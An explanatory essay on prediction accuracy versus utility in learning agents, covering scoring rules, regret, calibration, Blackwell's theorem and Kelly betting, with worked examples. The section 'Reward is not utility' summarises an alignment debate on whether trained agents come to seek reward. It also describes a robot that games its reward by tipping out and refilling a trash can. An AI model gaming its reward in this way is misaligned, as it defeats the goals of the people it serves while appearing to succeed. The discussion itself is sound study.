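# Prediction accuracy and utility as measures of what an agent has learned

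## What are error-based and indicator-based feedback?

An agent that learns (a person, an animal, a company or a computer program) can find out how it is doing in two ways. It can compare its predictions with what happened, or it can look at its results, such as points scored, money made or whether it survived. People judge weather forecasters mostly by their predictions and gamblers mostly by their winnings. Statistics, psychology, economics and machine learning all use both measures, but better predictions don't always lead to better results.

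Many learners receive both kinds of information at once. A dart thrower feels her wrist turn as she lets go, and predicts that the dart will land 20 cm to the left of the bullseye. It lands 20 cm to the right. Her score is exactly as bad as she expected, but her prediction of where the dart would land was off by 40 cm.

The dart example comes from *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, a study in which 40 people learned to press a button at the right moment after a tone. After each press, they predicted how early or late they had been, rated their confidence in that prediction, and then saw the true error. The researchers distinguish three quantities, which can be calculated for the dart. The error magnitude is the dart's distance from the target, 20 cm. The sensory prediction error is the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes,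 which is 40 cm because they are on opposite sides of the target. The reward prediction error is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. If the reward for a throw is minus its distance from the target in centimetres, this error is −20 − (−20) = 0.

Performance and prediction can therefore be good or bad independently of each other. A thrower can hit the bullseye while expecting a miss, or miss the board by a metre exactly as she predicted. The researchers make this as a conceptual point and did not measure it, so how often good performance and good prediction occur together in practice remains an open question.

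Error-based feedback compares a prediction with what happened, so it shows the direction of the error. Indicator-based feedback measures how well things went on some indicator, such as reward, profit or survival, without showing what would have been better. Movement scientists already use the term "error-based". In *Error-based and reinforcement learning in basketball free throw shooting*, the error signal shows the player how the throw failed, for instance that the ball fell to the left of the hoop. "Indicator-based" is only a descriptive label. Machine learning researchers usually call such feedback "evaluative", and they call its counterpart "instructive" feedback or supervised learning.

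In the movement literature, "error" can mean the difference between an outcome and a goal, rather than between an outcome and a forecast. *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage*, for example, describes an error as the vector from the hand's final position to a target. The two differences are the same for someone who expects to hit the target, but not for the dart thrower, who felt her wrist turn and so expected to miss.

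### One update of each kind

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3, and it rains. If rain is scored as 1 and a dry day as 0, her error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The error is positive, so the forecast should go up. A common learning rule moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the outcome. With a fraction of 0.1, the next forecast for a similar day is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37. If the day had stayed dry, the error would have been −0.3 and the next forecast 0.27.

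A forecast of 0.3 may still have been a good forecast even though it rained. If it rains on 30% of such days, upward corrections of 0.07 occur 30% of the time and downward corrections of 0.03 occur 70% of the time. These cancel on average, so the forecast ends up fluctuating around the true frequency. A single outcome also lets the forecaster score forecasts she never made. Her squared error was 0.7² = 0.49, but it would have been 0.25 with a forecast of 0.5 and 0.01 with a forecast of 0.9.

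The same person now faces three slot machines, A, B and C. She plays A and it pays 5. This was a better choice than B if B would have paid 2 and a worse one if B would have paid 9, but she sees a payoff of 5 either way. She can revise her estimate of A, say from 4 to 4.1 by the rule above, but her estimates of B and C don't change.

Revising her estimate for A also corrects an error, since she had predicted 4 and received 5. So the same payoff is error-based feedback on her *prediction* about A and indicator-based feedback on her *choice* of A. The kind of feedback depends on what the learner has to improve and whether the signal shows how to improve it.

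### Exploration and credit

In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich describe a mobile phone user looking for a signal where coverage is poor. The signal bars show how strong reception is at the user's current spot but not which way to walk, so the user has to move around and compare readings. In a supervised version of the task, someone would tell the user where reception is best in a set of sample locations.

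The need to explore is a matter of logic. Barto and Dietterich point out that someone looking up "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can recognise the entry on sight and stop. Finding the better of two options, however, requires examining both, because "better" is a relative property. *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently* describes the same problem in reaching experiments. When experimenters replace the cursor that shows the hand's position with a signal that indicates only success or failure, the participant learns neither the direction nor the size of the error and has to try out movements to find the ones that work.

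Exploration also affects what evidence a learner sees. In standard supervised learning, examples come from a fixed source regardless of what the learner does, but a learner that acts chooses its own examples. If it has bad luck with B early on, it may stop trying B and get no more evidence about it.

The second burden is credit assignment, or working out which parts of a strategy deserve credit or blame for a result. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a learner that gets feedback on how well a whole strategy is doing and wants to use it to adjust the strategy's interacting pieces. In Barto and Dietterich's chess example, the reward is zero until the end of the game and then 1, 0 or −1 for a win, a draw or a loss. A player who loses after forty moves knows that something went wrong, but not where. The University of Wisconsin overview *Reinforcement Learning* divides the difficulty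 into a temporal part (which of the forty moves was responsible) and a structural part (which component of the system that chose the move was responsible).

Prediction errors make both parts easier. A supervised learner gets feedback on each output as it makes it, so it doesn't have to work out which earlier output the feedback is about. In a neural network, the training procedure can also calculate from the error which way to adjust each internal connection. Many learning programs improve by following a gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. The underlying difference, according to Barto and Dietterich, is that a supervised learner can compute this direction from one example, whereas for a learner that works from reward it depends on the relative rewards of two or more actions.

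Predictions can help even when the aim is a better score, because they can distinguish between misses that score the same. If the dart thrower throws just as she intended and misses, she should change her idea of the right angle. If she felt the dart slip and predicted the miss, she should keep her idea of the right angle, because the miss is no evidence against it.

### The actor and the critic

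Many programs that learn from reward have a part that learns from errors. In an actor-critic system, this part is the critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. The actor holds the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

Suppose the critic values the current position at 4. The actor makes a move that earns an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a position the critic values at 6. Designers usually discount future reward slightly, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the 6 counts as 5.4. The later evidence therefore totals 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, which is 2.4 more than the critic predicted.

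The critic and the actor both use this number. The critic moves its estimate towards 6.4 (to 4.24, if the step is again a tenth of the error). The actor becomes more likely to make that move in that position. Over many rounds, the critic's rule shrinks such differences towards zero, while the actor's rule makes moves that produce large positive differences more likely.

The 2.4 is a reward prediction error, which Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction error coding*, defines as the difference between received and predicted reward. He reports that most dopamine neurons in the midbrains of humans, monkeys and rodents signal this error. It is an error signal about an indicator. For the critic it works as error-based feedback, because its sign shows whether the estimate was too low or too high. For the actor it remains evaluative, because it shows that the move went better than expected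 but not whether an untried move would have gone better still.

A system like this can keep predicting perfectly while following a poor policy. Suppose the actor always plays machine A, which pays a steady 5, and the critic learns to predict 5. The reward prediction error is then zero on every round, so if machine B pays 9, the system can't learn that from the error.

The critic's errors are also a little less trustworthy than the weather forecaster's. The forecaster's prediction is compared with whether it actually rained, but the 6.4 in the example is mostly the critic's own estimate of the next position, which may be wrong. Barto and Dietterich do not count such methods as true supervised learning because the targets come from the learner's estimates of future states, not from a teacher.

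### Measuring accuracy and measuring results

Comparing the accuracy of two forecasters requires a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −0.357 if the event happens and −1.204 if it does not.

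Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. For a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7, the table shows the expected score for various stated forecasts, with absolute error for comparison.

| Stated forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
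|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

She gets the best result in the Brier and log columns by reporting her true belief, but under absolute error she does best by claiming certainty she does not have. Saying 0.9 instead of 0.7 worsens her expected Brier score by 0.04, the square of the gap between the two numbers. It worsens her expected log score by about 0.154. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected loss in log score from using one probability distribution when another is true.

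Two proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently, so a claim that one is more accurate needs to name the rule. Suppose it rains on 97 days out of 100, and one forecaster gives a 99.9% chance of rain every day while another gives 90%. The first has the better Brier score (0.030 against 0.034) but the worse log score (−0.208 against −0.171), because the log rule heavily penalizes the 99.9% forecasts on the three dry days.

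Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the days on which a calibrated forecaster says 70%, it rains on 70%. It is a weaker virtue than it sounds. Take a town where it rains on 50 days in 100. One forecaster says 50% every day. Another says 90% on fifty of the days, of which 45 turn out wet, and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, and only the second is any help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. (The button-pressing study uses "confidence calibration" in another sense, for how closely a person's confidence tracks the precision of that person's predictions.)

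Results are usually measured by regret, the utility lost compared with the best available choice. The lecture slides *Multi-arm Bandits* (2022) define regret as the opportunity loss on one step and total regret as the sum over all steps, so maximizing total reward is the same as minimizing total regret. Suppose machines A, B and C always pay 5, 9 and 2. A player who always chooses A has a regret of 4 per round, or 12 after three rounds. A player who tries each machine once and then stays with B has a total regret of 4 + 0 + 7 = 11 after three rounds, which is already lower, and adds none afterwards.

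For training, it matters that a forecaster can compute her own Brier score from her records, while a player cannot compute her own regret. As Barto and Dietterich observe, the player would need to know the best option already, and then she would have no use for the calculation. Regret is mostly useful to an outside observer who knows what all the machines pay.

### Reward is not utility

Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent or for whoever is judging it. Reward is the number that a learning system receives during training. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people should not treat the two as the same thing, as they often do. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The press changes the robot's network so that the behaviour becomes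 more likely in similar situations. This can happen without the robot ever representing the button, let alone wanting someone to press it.

Turner concludes that reward works as a schedule of reinforcement that shapes the agent, and does not express how good outcomes are. He also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to care about reward primarily and for its own sake. One objection is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward, such as clearing away trash. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it.

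Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed this prediction in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, doing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeker over time. He also doubted that incomplete exploration alone would lead an agent to want task completion instead of reward, unless the two matched perfectly in practice, which he thought was a demanding condition. Steven Byrnes replied that reward and task completion may go together in the first examples a learner meets, so it could come to want either or both. Turner allows that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and a note he added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward without learning a model of the world.

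Measurement requires only the distinction between reward and utility, which holds even if Christiano is right. His reward-seeking agent would be one whose utility happened to coincide with its reward. The robot's owner has a utility of her own. If the robot learned to tip out the can and fill it again, it would earn a high reward without making her kitchen any cleaner, and we could not tell from the reward record what the robot itself valued.

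### Three separate questions

Accuracy and utility can be defined separately, since the Brier score uses only forecasts and outcomes, and regret uses only the payoffs of choices. But an employer who pays a forecaster by her Brier score makes her income depend on her accuracy. Barto and Dietterich describe the general method, which is to turn any supervised task into a reward task by giving larger rewards for smaller losses. The reverse conversion is not possible in general, because a supervised learner has to reconstruct a whole function, while a reward learner only has to find the input where the reward is highest.

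Prediction accuracy and utility can rank the same learners in opposite orders. Suppose machines A, B and C pay 5, 9 and 2. One player predicts 50, 90 and 20 and correctly picks B. Another predicts 7.1, 6.9 and 2, which is much more accurate, but picks A. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, argue that using accuracy as a stand-in for usefulness can mislead researchers, and they demonstrate the conflict with a thought experiment and an agent in the video game Minecraft. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a program that learns to steer by copying an expert driver. It may match the expert 99.99% of the time and still crash, because one mistake can take it off the road, where the expert never drove and so left no example to copy.

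Both answers leave open whether one learner can be *trained* on one measure without the other. A forecaster with no influence on the weather can learn from errors alone, and the phone user can find a signal without forecasting anything. The two measures are harder to separate in an actor-critic system. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, and the critic learns only from the consequences of the actor's moves, so a change in either alters what the other learns from. With human learners, an experimenter can at least control which feedback they receive. Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) did this in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, giving people in a reaching task each kind of feedback alone and then both together.

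## When does better prediction guarantee better results?

A factory owner has a machine that may fail this month. A repair costs 1 and prevents the failure, while a failure costs 10. The true chance of failure is 0.15, so if she does nothing she expects to lose 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. The repair costs less than that, so she should pay for it, as she should whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.1.

Forecaster A puts the chance at 0.05 and forecaster B puts it at 0.40. A is closer to the true value of 0.15, with a smaller squared error (0.01 against 0.0625) and a smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence (0.070 against 0.149). But a client who trusts A skips the repair and has an expected loss of 1.5, while a client who trusts B repairs the machine and loses 1. A's forecast leads to the worse result because it falls below the probability at which repair becomes worthwhile, while the true value is above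 it.

A better forecast does guarantee results at least as good when it lies between the truth and the worse forecast. Suppose forecaster C says 0.20. C's client chooses wrongly only at repair prices where B's client does too, so C's client never does worse. A and B err in opposite directions, so each misleads some clients whom the other would not.

Meteorologists have long distinguished the quality of a forecast from its value to the people who use it. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) cites Murphy (1993) for this distinction, along with later work that values forecasts by their users' costs and losses. This reasoning also shows how quality and value are connected.

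### Squared error as an average over decisions

Suppose many owners have machines with the same chance of failure but pay different prices for a repair. Let c be the cost of a repair as a share of the loss it avoids, which is 0.1 for the first owner. An owner who knew the true chance of failure, p*, would repair whenever it exceeded c, and an owner who trusts a forecast p applies the same rule to p.

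If p and p* are on the same side of c, the forecast leads to the right action and the regret is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the regret is |p* − c| as a share of the loss avoided. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) uses the same expression for the excess cost of a wrong action. For A's client, the regret is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The loss avoided is 10, so she loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by skipping the repair.

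Now let c be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A forecast misleads only the owners whose c lies between p and p*. An owner with c close to p* loses almost nothing, because acting and not acting are then about equally good. An owner with c close to p loses almost the whole gap |p − p*|. Adding up the regret across this range gives the area of a triangle whose base and height are both |p − p*|:

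average regret = (p − p*)²/2

Half the squared error is therefore the utility lost, or regret, averaged over many tasks. A misleads owners with c between 0.05 and 0.15, for an average regret of 0.005. B misleads owners with c between 0.15 and 0.40, for an average regret of 0.03125. If a failure costs 10, the averages are 0.05 and 0.3125 per machine. For instance, an owner whose repair costs 3 would follow B and spend 3 to avoid an expected loss of 1.5. A is the better forecaster on average across all owners, even though B is better for the owner who can repair for 1.

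The Brier score, which uses the actual outcome in place of p*, has the same interpretation. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) compares each decision with the one someone who knew the outcome in advance would have made. On that comparison, even a perfect probability forecast has a cost, because nobody knows which machines will fail. The theorem in the main text equates the average cost with the Brier score, but the proof in the appendix has a factor of 2 that makes it half the Brier score, which agrees with the triangle.

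Few real users have decision thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues show how much this matters with data on breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to patients whose risk exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 1.66% to 3% depending on the guideline. The researchers trained two versions of the same kind of prediction model, one standard and one adjusted to do well around a 2% threshold. The adjusted model had a much worse Brier score over all thresholds (0.0415 against 0.0263), but a better average score within the range doctors use (0.000545 against 0.000662).

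To calculate the restricted score, first lower every forecast above 3% to 3% and raise every forecast below 1.66% to 1.66%. This adjustment doesn't change the treatment decision at any threshold in the range. The restricted score is the Brier score of the adjusted forecasts minus the score that perfect foresight would get after the same adjustment. The case covers only one dataset, though the ranking did not change when the ends of the range were moved moderately. The interpretation also requires that treatment have the same downside whether or not the patient would have developed cancer.

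Evaluators often use a cruder measure, the share of yes-or-no calls that are right. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024 and found that this measure was the most common one at two of them. It treats a false alarm and a missed failure as equally bad, which amounts to setting c at 0.5. A program that always answers "no failure" is right for about 85% of such machines, yet an owner who follows it loses 1.5 per machine when a repair would cost 1.

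### Other scoring rules weight the tasks differently

Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) developed a way to compare forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions as special cases. A weight on each possible task links the scoring rules to the choices. On this view, *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes a proper scoring rule as the expected utility of a portfolio of future yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invest or treat a patient.

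Let w(c) be the weight on owners whose cost share is c. If a machine fails, every owner with c above the forecast p wrongly left it alone and lost 1 − c, which is the failure minus the repair money saved. If the machine keeps working, every owner with c below p paid c for nothing. The two possible scores are therefore:

- penalty if it fails = the integral of (1 − c)w(c) from p to 1
- penalty if it works = the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to p

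A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)² and p², the Brier score. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the log score with its sign reversed. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) also works out the weights for the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The table shows the weight each rule puts on three tasks. Only the relative weights within a column matter, because doubling every weight in a column doesn't change the ranking of forecasters.

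| Cost share c | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 101 | 1.03 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 11.1 | 1.35 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |

The log score puts about 25 times as much weight on a task with a cost share of 0.01 as on one with a cost share of 0.5, so it suits a forecaster whose clients take cheap precautions against disasters. The spherical score suits clients who mostly need to know whether something is more likely than not.

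Levinstein weights each task by the probability density of facing it multiplied by the stakes expected if it comes up. For example, he would buy different amounts of insurance if the chance of his house burning down were 0.01 rather than 0.0001, so his losses resemble the log score over that range. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't affect anything he does, and the log score greatly overweights it. For rain, where he expects to decide about umbrellas and picnics, he thinks the spherical score is a good approximation.

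In practice, the choice of scoring rule can change which forecasting system ranks higher. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares several real systems and finds that the Brier and log scores rank two of them, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite order.

Conversely, *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that if an agent always takes the action that looks best given the forecast, the agent's loss is itself a proper scoring rule. For the owner with c = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 when the forecast was below 0.1 and the machine failed, and 0.1 when the forecast was above 0.1 and the machine kept working. A's expected penalty is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 and B's is 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085. The difference, 0.05, is again the regret of A's client.

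A forecast that is more accurate by this rule always gives this owner a better expected result, because the rule measures her payoff. But it ignores differences between forecasts that don't affect her payoff. For example, it gives forecasts of 0.11 and 0.99 the same score, though an owner with a different repair bill may need to tell them apart.

### When one source is better for everyone

Some improvements in information should suit everyone, whatever their costs. These are easier to identify by comparing whole sources of information rather than single forecasts. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, of which 150 will fail. A sensitive alarm lights up for all 150, but also for 350 machines that won't fail. A strict alarm lights up for only 75 of the 150 and no others.

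We can turn either alarm into a calibrated forecast. The chance of failure is 150/500 = 0.30 when the sensitive alarm is lit and 0 when it is dark. The chance is 1 when the strict alarm is lit and 75/925 = 0.081 when it is dark. The table gives the total cost of repairs and failures for owners who act on these probabilities.

| Information | Repair costs 1 | Repair costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1,000 | 1,500 |
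| Sensitive alarm | 500 | 1,500 |
| Strict alarm | 825 | 1,125 |

The sensitive alarm is better when a repair costs 1, because it lets the owner safely leave 500 machines alone. If a repair costs 5, a 0.30 chance of failure is too low to justify one, so the sensitive alarm never changes the decision and has no value. The strict alarm has the better Brier score, 0.069 against 0.105, but it gives worse results for an owner who can repair for 1. So accuracy and results can conflict even when forecasts are well calibrated.

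The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s exactly when such conflicts can't arise. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states his theorem, three conditions are equivalent:

- The worse source is a garbling of the better one, meaning that someone could produce it by taking the better source's readings and adding noise.
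- Every decision strategy available with the worse source is also available with the better one.
- Every decision-maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule likes the better source at least as much, whatever her prior beliefs and her losses.

Suppose a loose wire garbles the sensitive alarm by reversing one reading in ten at random. No owner gains from this. The alarm now lights up on 135 failing machines and 365 sound ones, and stays dark on 15 failing machines. The owner whose repairs cost 1 pays 500 for repairs and 150 for failures, a total of 650 instead of 500. The owner whose repairs cost 5 still ignores the alarm and pays 1,500.

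One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Anyone with the better source can add the noise herself and copy what a user of the worse source would do, so she can't be worse off. The other half is more surprising. It shows that if a source is never better than its rival for anyone, it must be a garbling, or degraded copy, of that rival. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this with the separating hyperplane theorem, a result in geometry about drawing a flat boundary between a convex set and a point outside it. If a source is not a garbling of its rival, the boundary gives payoffs under which the source does better than the rival.

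Neither of the two original alarms is a degraded copy of the other. If the strict alarm lights, the machine is certain to fail. Scrambling the sensitive alarm's readings could never provide that certainty, because the sensitive alarm also lights for sound machines. But when the sensitive alarm stays dark, the machine is certain to be sound, which the strict alarm can never establish.

For most pairs of sources, neither is better for every user. For a yes-or-no event, we can plot each source's expected loss against c, and one source is at least as good for every user only if its curve never rises above the other's. Two sources developed separately will usually make different kinds of mistakes, so their curves cross somewhere. A scoring rule can still rank them, since it averages over c, but some users will do better with the lower-ranked source. Blackwell's ranking leaves such pairs unranked,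 so mathematicians call it a partial order.

Having both alarms is better than having either one, however, because ignoring an alarm is a way of degrading the pair.

### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a general argument that looking at free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, judged by her own beliefs. Suppose the factory owner believes the chance of failure is 0.15 and plans to repair the machine at a cost of 1. She is then offered a free reading from the sensitive alarm. She expects it to light up half the time, in which case she will still repair and pay 1. The other half of the time she will learn that the machine is sound and pay nothing. The reading therefore lowers her expected cost from 1 to 0.5.

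The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Before looking, the agent has to choose one action for all possible readings. After looking, she can choose a separate action for each reading, and she can still choose the same action every time if she likes. In symbols, with a for the action and s for the reading:

average over s of [max over a of EU(a given s)] ≥ max over a of [average over s of EU(a given s)]

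EU is expected utility, and the right-hand side is her expected utility if she doesn't look. The two sides are equal when the same action is best for every reading, so information that can't change her decision has no value for that decision. This is why the sensitive alarm is worthless to an owner whose repairs cost 5.

Good's argument assumes that the information is free and that the agent updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that looking does not affect the machine or the payoffs. If a supplier sees her checking the alarm and doubles the price of repairs, she may be worse off for having looked.

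The guarantee covers only the results she expects given her own beliefs. Suppose the alarm is broken and never lights up, but she believes it works. She takes every unlit alarm as proof that the machine is sound, skips every repair and loses 1.5 per machine on average, when without the alarm she would have lost 1. Before looking, she expected the alarm to reduce her average loss by 0.5, but it increases it by 0.5. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because her mistake was in what she already believed about the alarm.

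This question matters to anyone who publishes forecasts for people with different needs and levels of understanding. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) counts a forecast as useful only if no farmer is worse off in expectation for receiving it and at least one is better off. Guaranteeing that a forecast has value requires stronger assumptions about it for farmers who take the published probabilities at face value than for those who correctly combine the forecast with what they already know.

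### Betting in proportion to belief

In a well-known betting task that John Kelly of Bell Labs analysed in 1956, a standard accuracy score and the result agree exactly. A bettor can buy tickets on each possible outcome. A ticket on outcome i costs q_i and pays 1 if i happens, and the prices of all the tickets add up to 1. She spends her whole wealth every round, putting a fraction p_i on outcome i, where p_i is the probability she gives it.

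If outcome i happens, her money on i has bought p_i/q_i tickets for each unit of wealth, so her wealth is multiplied by p_i/q_i. Repeated multiplication is easiest to follow in logarithms, which turn it into addition. If the true probabilities are p*, the expected growth in the logarithm of her wealth per round is:

Σ p*_i ln(p_i/q_i) = Σ p*_i ln p_i − Σ p*_i ln q_i

The first sum on the right is the expected log score of her beliefs, and the second is the expected log score of the prices, treated as a forecast. Adding and subtracting Σ p*_i ln p*_i turns the difference into D(p*||q) − D(p*||p), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The growth rate of her wealth therefore equals her expected log score minus the market's.

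Suppose the market agrees with B, so that a ticket on failure costs 0.40 and a ticket on no failure costs 0.60. A divides her wealth between the tickets according to her own belief, putting 0.05 of it on failure and 0.95 on no failure. If the machine fails, her wealth is multiplied by 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, and if it keeps working, by 0.95/0.60 = 1.583. Her expected log growth is 0.15 × ln 0.125 + 0.85 × ln 1.583 = 0.079, which equals 0.149 − 0.070, so her wealth typically grows by about 8% a round. With the same machine and the same probabilities, A's forecast costs the factory owner money but increases the bettor's wealth.

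If A knew the true chance, her growth would rise to 0.149, the most any strategy of this kind could achieve at these prices. If the prices also matched the true chance, she would earn nothing. She makes money because her forecast is more accurate than the prices, so with the same forecast she can earn a lot in one market and lose money in another where the prices are more accurate.

The log score fits betting because the bettor's position covers the whole range of odds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks this in a simulated betting game. The gap in growth between a bettor using a given forecasting method and one with the best possible forecasts should equal the method's extra loss at each threshold c, weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)) and summed over all thresholds. The two calculations agreed to four decimal places for every method tested. One method, which averaged several forecasts,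 fell short by 0.0891 bits per round in both calculations.

The identity holds only when the bettor bets according to her beliefs and reinvests everything, the bookmaker takes no cut, and her bets do not move the prices. Someone who bets a fixed sum each time, or who wants the most money after one round, has a different utility and so a different scoring rule. Real bettors also pay fees and choose which bets to take, so their profits may not match their log scores.

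### Forecasting for users one doesn't know

When a designer knows who will use a forecast, she can train the forecasting system directly on how well the resulting decisions turn out. Researchers call this decision-focused learning. A public weather service can't train its system this way, because it doesn't know the utilities of the farmers, pilots and people planning picnics who use its forecasts.

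Kleinberg and colleagues prove that forecasts with a good Brier score can still harm some of these users. Their example happens to use the same threshold as the repair. An event happens in half of all rounds. Each time, a forecaster says that it is certain to happen or certain not to, and she is right 80% of the time. Her average Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 0.5.

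An agent uses the forecasts to choose a side in a bet at 9-to-1 odds. Betting on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while betting against it loses 0.9 if it happens and wins 0.1 if it doesn't. An agent who is always given a forecast of 0.5 bets on the event every time and earns an average of 0.4 a round. An agent who follows the more accurate forecaster switches sides as her forecasts change and earns only 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same problem arises under every bounded proper scoring rule. A forecaster can score as well as the constant forecast and still leave some agent worse off by a steady amount every round.

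The forecaster in the example is overconfident. When she says 0, the event still happens 20% of the time, which is above the 10% at which betting becomes worthwhile. If she said 0.2 instead of 0 and 0.8 instead of 1, the agent would bet on the event every time and earn 0.4. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes correcting forecasts in this way, by replacing each one with how often the event happened when that forecast was given, and notes that users can then trust the forecasts whatever their task.

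Calibration protects users in two ways. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that the best response to a calibrated forecast is to act as if it were the true probability. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for any agent with payoffs between −1 and 1, total regret is at most four times the forecaster's total calibration error. Regret is how far the agent's payoff falls short of that of an agent who knows only the event's overall frequency.

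That standard is easy to meet. Even the forecaster who says 50% every day in the rainy town meets it. Calibrated forecasts don't mislead their users on average, but they aren't necessarily informative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) also makes this distinction.

Calibration is also more than users need. Suppose a forecaster always says 0.5 for an event that happens half the time. If we move each forecast by a different tiny amount towards what will happen, every number appears only once, and the event follows it either always or never. The usual measure of calibration error becomes very large, though no user is worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose U-calibration error, the largest regret that the forecasts cause under any bounded proper scoring rule. Every agent's average regret vanishes if and only if this error stays small relative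 to the number of rounds.

This weaker requirement is easier to meet. Even when an adversary picks the outcomes, a forecaster can keep U-calibration error over T rounds to the order of √T. Earlier work had proved that no forecaster can guarantee ordinary calibration error below the order of T^0.528, and the methods that Kleinberg and colleagues cite achieve T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

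*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes another condition, decision calibration, for forecasts of events with more than two possible outcomes. The forecaster chooses a set of loss functions, and the guarantees apply only to users whose losses belong to it. Such a user can correctly work out her average loss from the forecasts, and she can't reduce it by switching to a decision rule designed for another loss in the set. The guarantees hold on average over the whole population, so they don't cover a particular patient or machine.

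Later research has improved these guarantees. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, noticed that protecting every user increased regret for the users who were easiest to protect. If a user's loss is squared error, a forecaster that simply reports the running average can keep regret growing only with the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. U-calibrated methods add random noise to their forecasts to protect users with sharp thresholds. Even if the event never happens, one earlier method has at least a 12% chance of forecasting it with certainty in each of roughly the first √T rounds. Frongillo and colleagues use a different kind of noise, which shrinks as the record grows, and get logarithmic regret for smooth losses and nearly √T regret for all others.

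*Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) improves the bound for events with K possible outcomes to 4√(KT), again with logarithmic regret for smooth losses. The bound applies to each user's expected regret, but does not cover the expected regret of whichever user turns out to have done worst, which can be larger.

Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts calibrated by the usual squared measure are calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. Such calibration is equivalent to leaving no agent with bounded utility any lasting regret. "Calibeating", which means scoring at least as well as a rival forecaster would after perfect recalibration, does not carry over from one score to another in this way. Foster and Hart construct two calibrated forecasters, one of whom matches the other on squared error but not on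 the spherical score. Similarly, the strict alarm beats the sensitive one on squared error but still costs some owners more.

In Foster and Hart's remedy, the new forecaster groups the rounds by both the rival's forecast and her own, and aims to do at least as well as if she had known the frequency in each group. A user with any bounded utility then loses nothing by ignoring the rival. As with Blackwell's theorem, this general guarantee comes from keeping all the information the rival had, and a better average score alone does not provide it.

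Users also need a way to check a forecaster's claims from a limited record. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) treats this as an auditing problem, in which the auditor must estimate calibration error from a random sample of forecasts and outcomes. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for measures that limit the harm to any user and that an auditor can estimate from a small sample.

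### The conditions behind the guarantees

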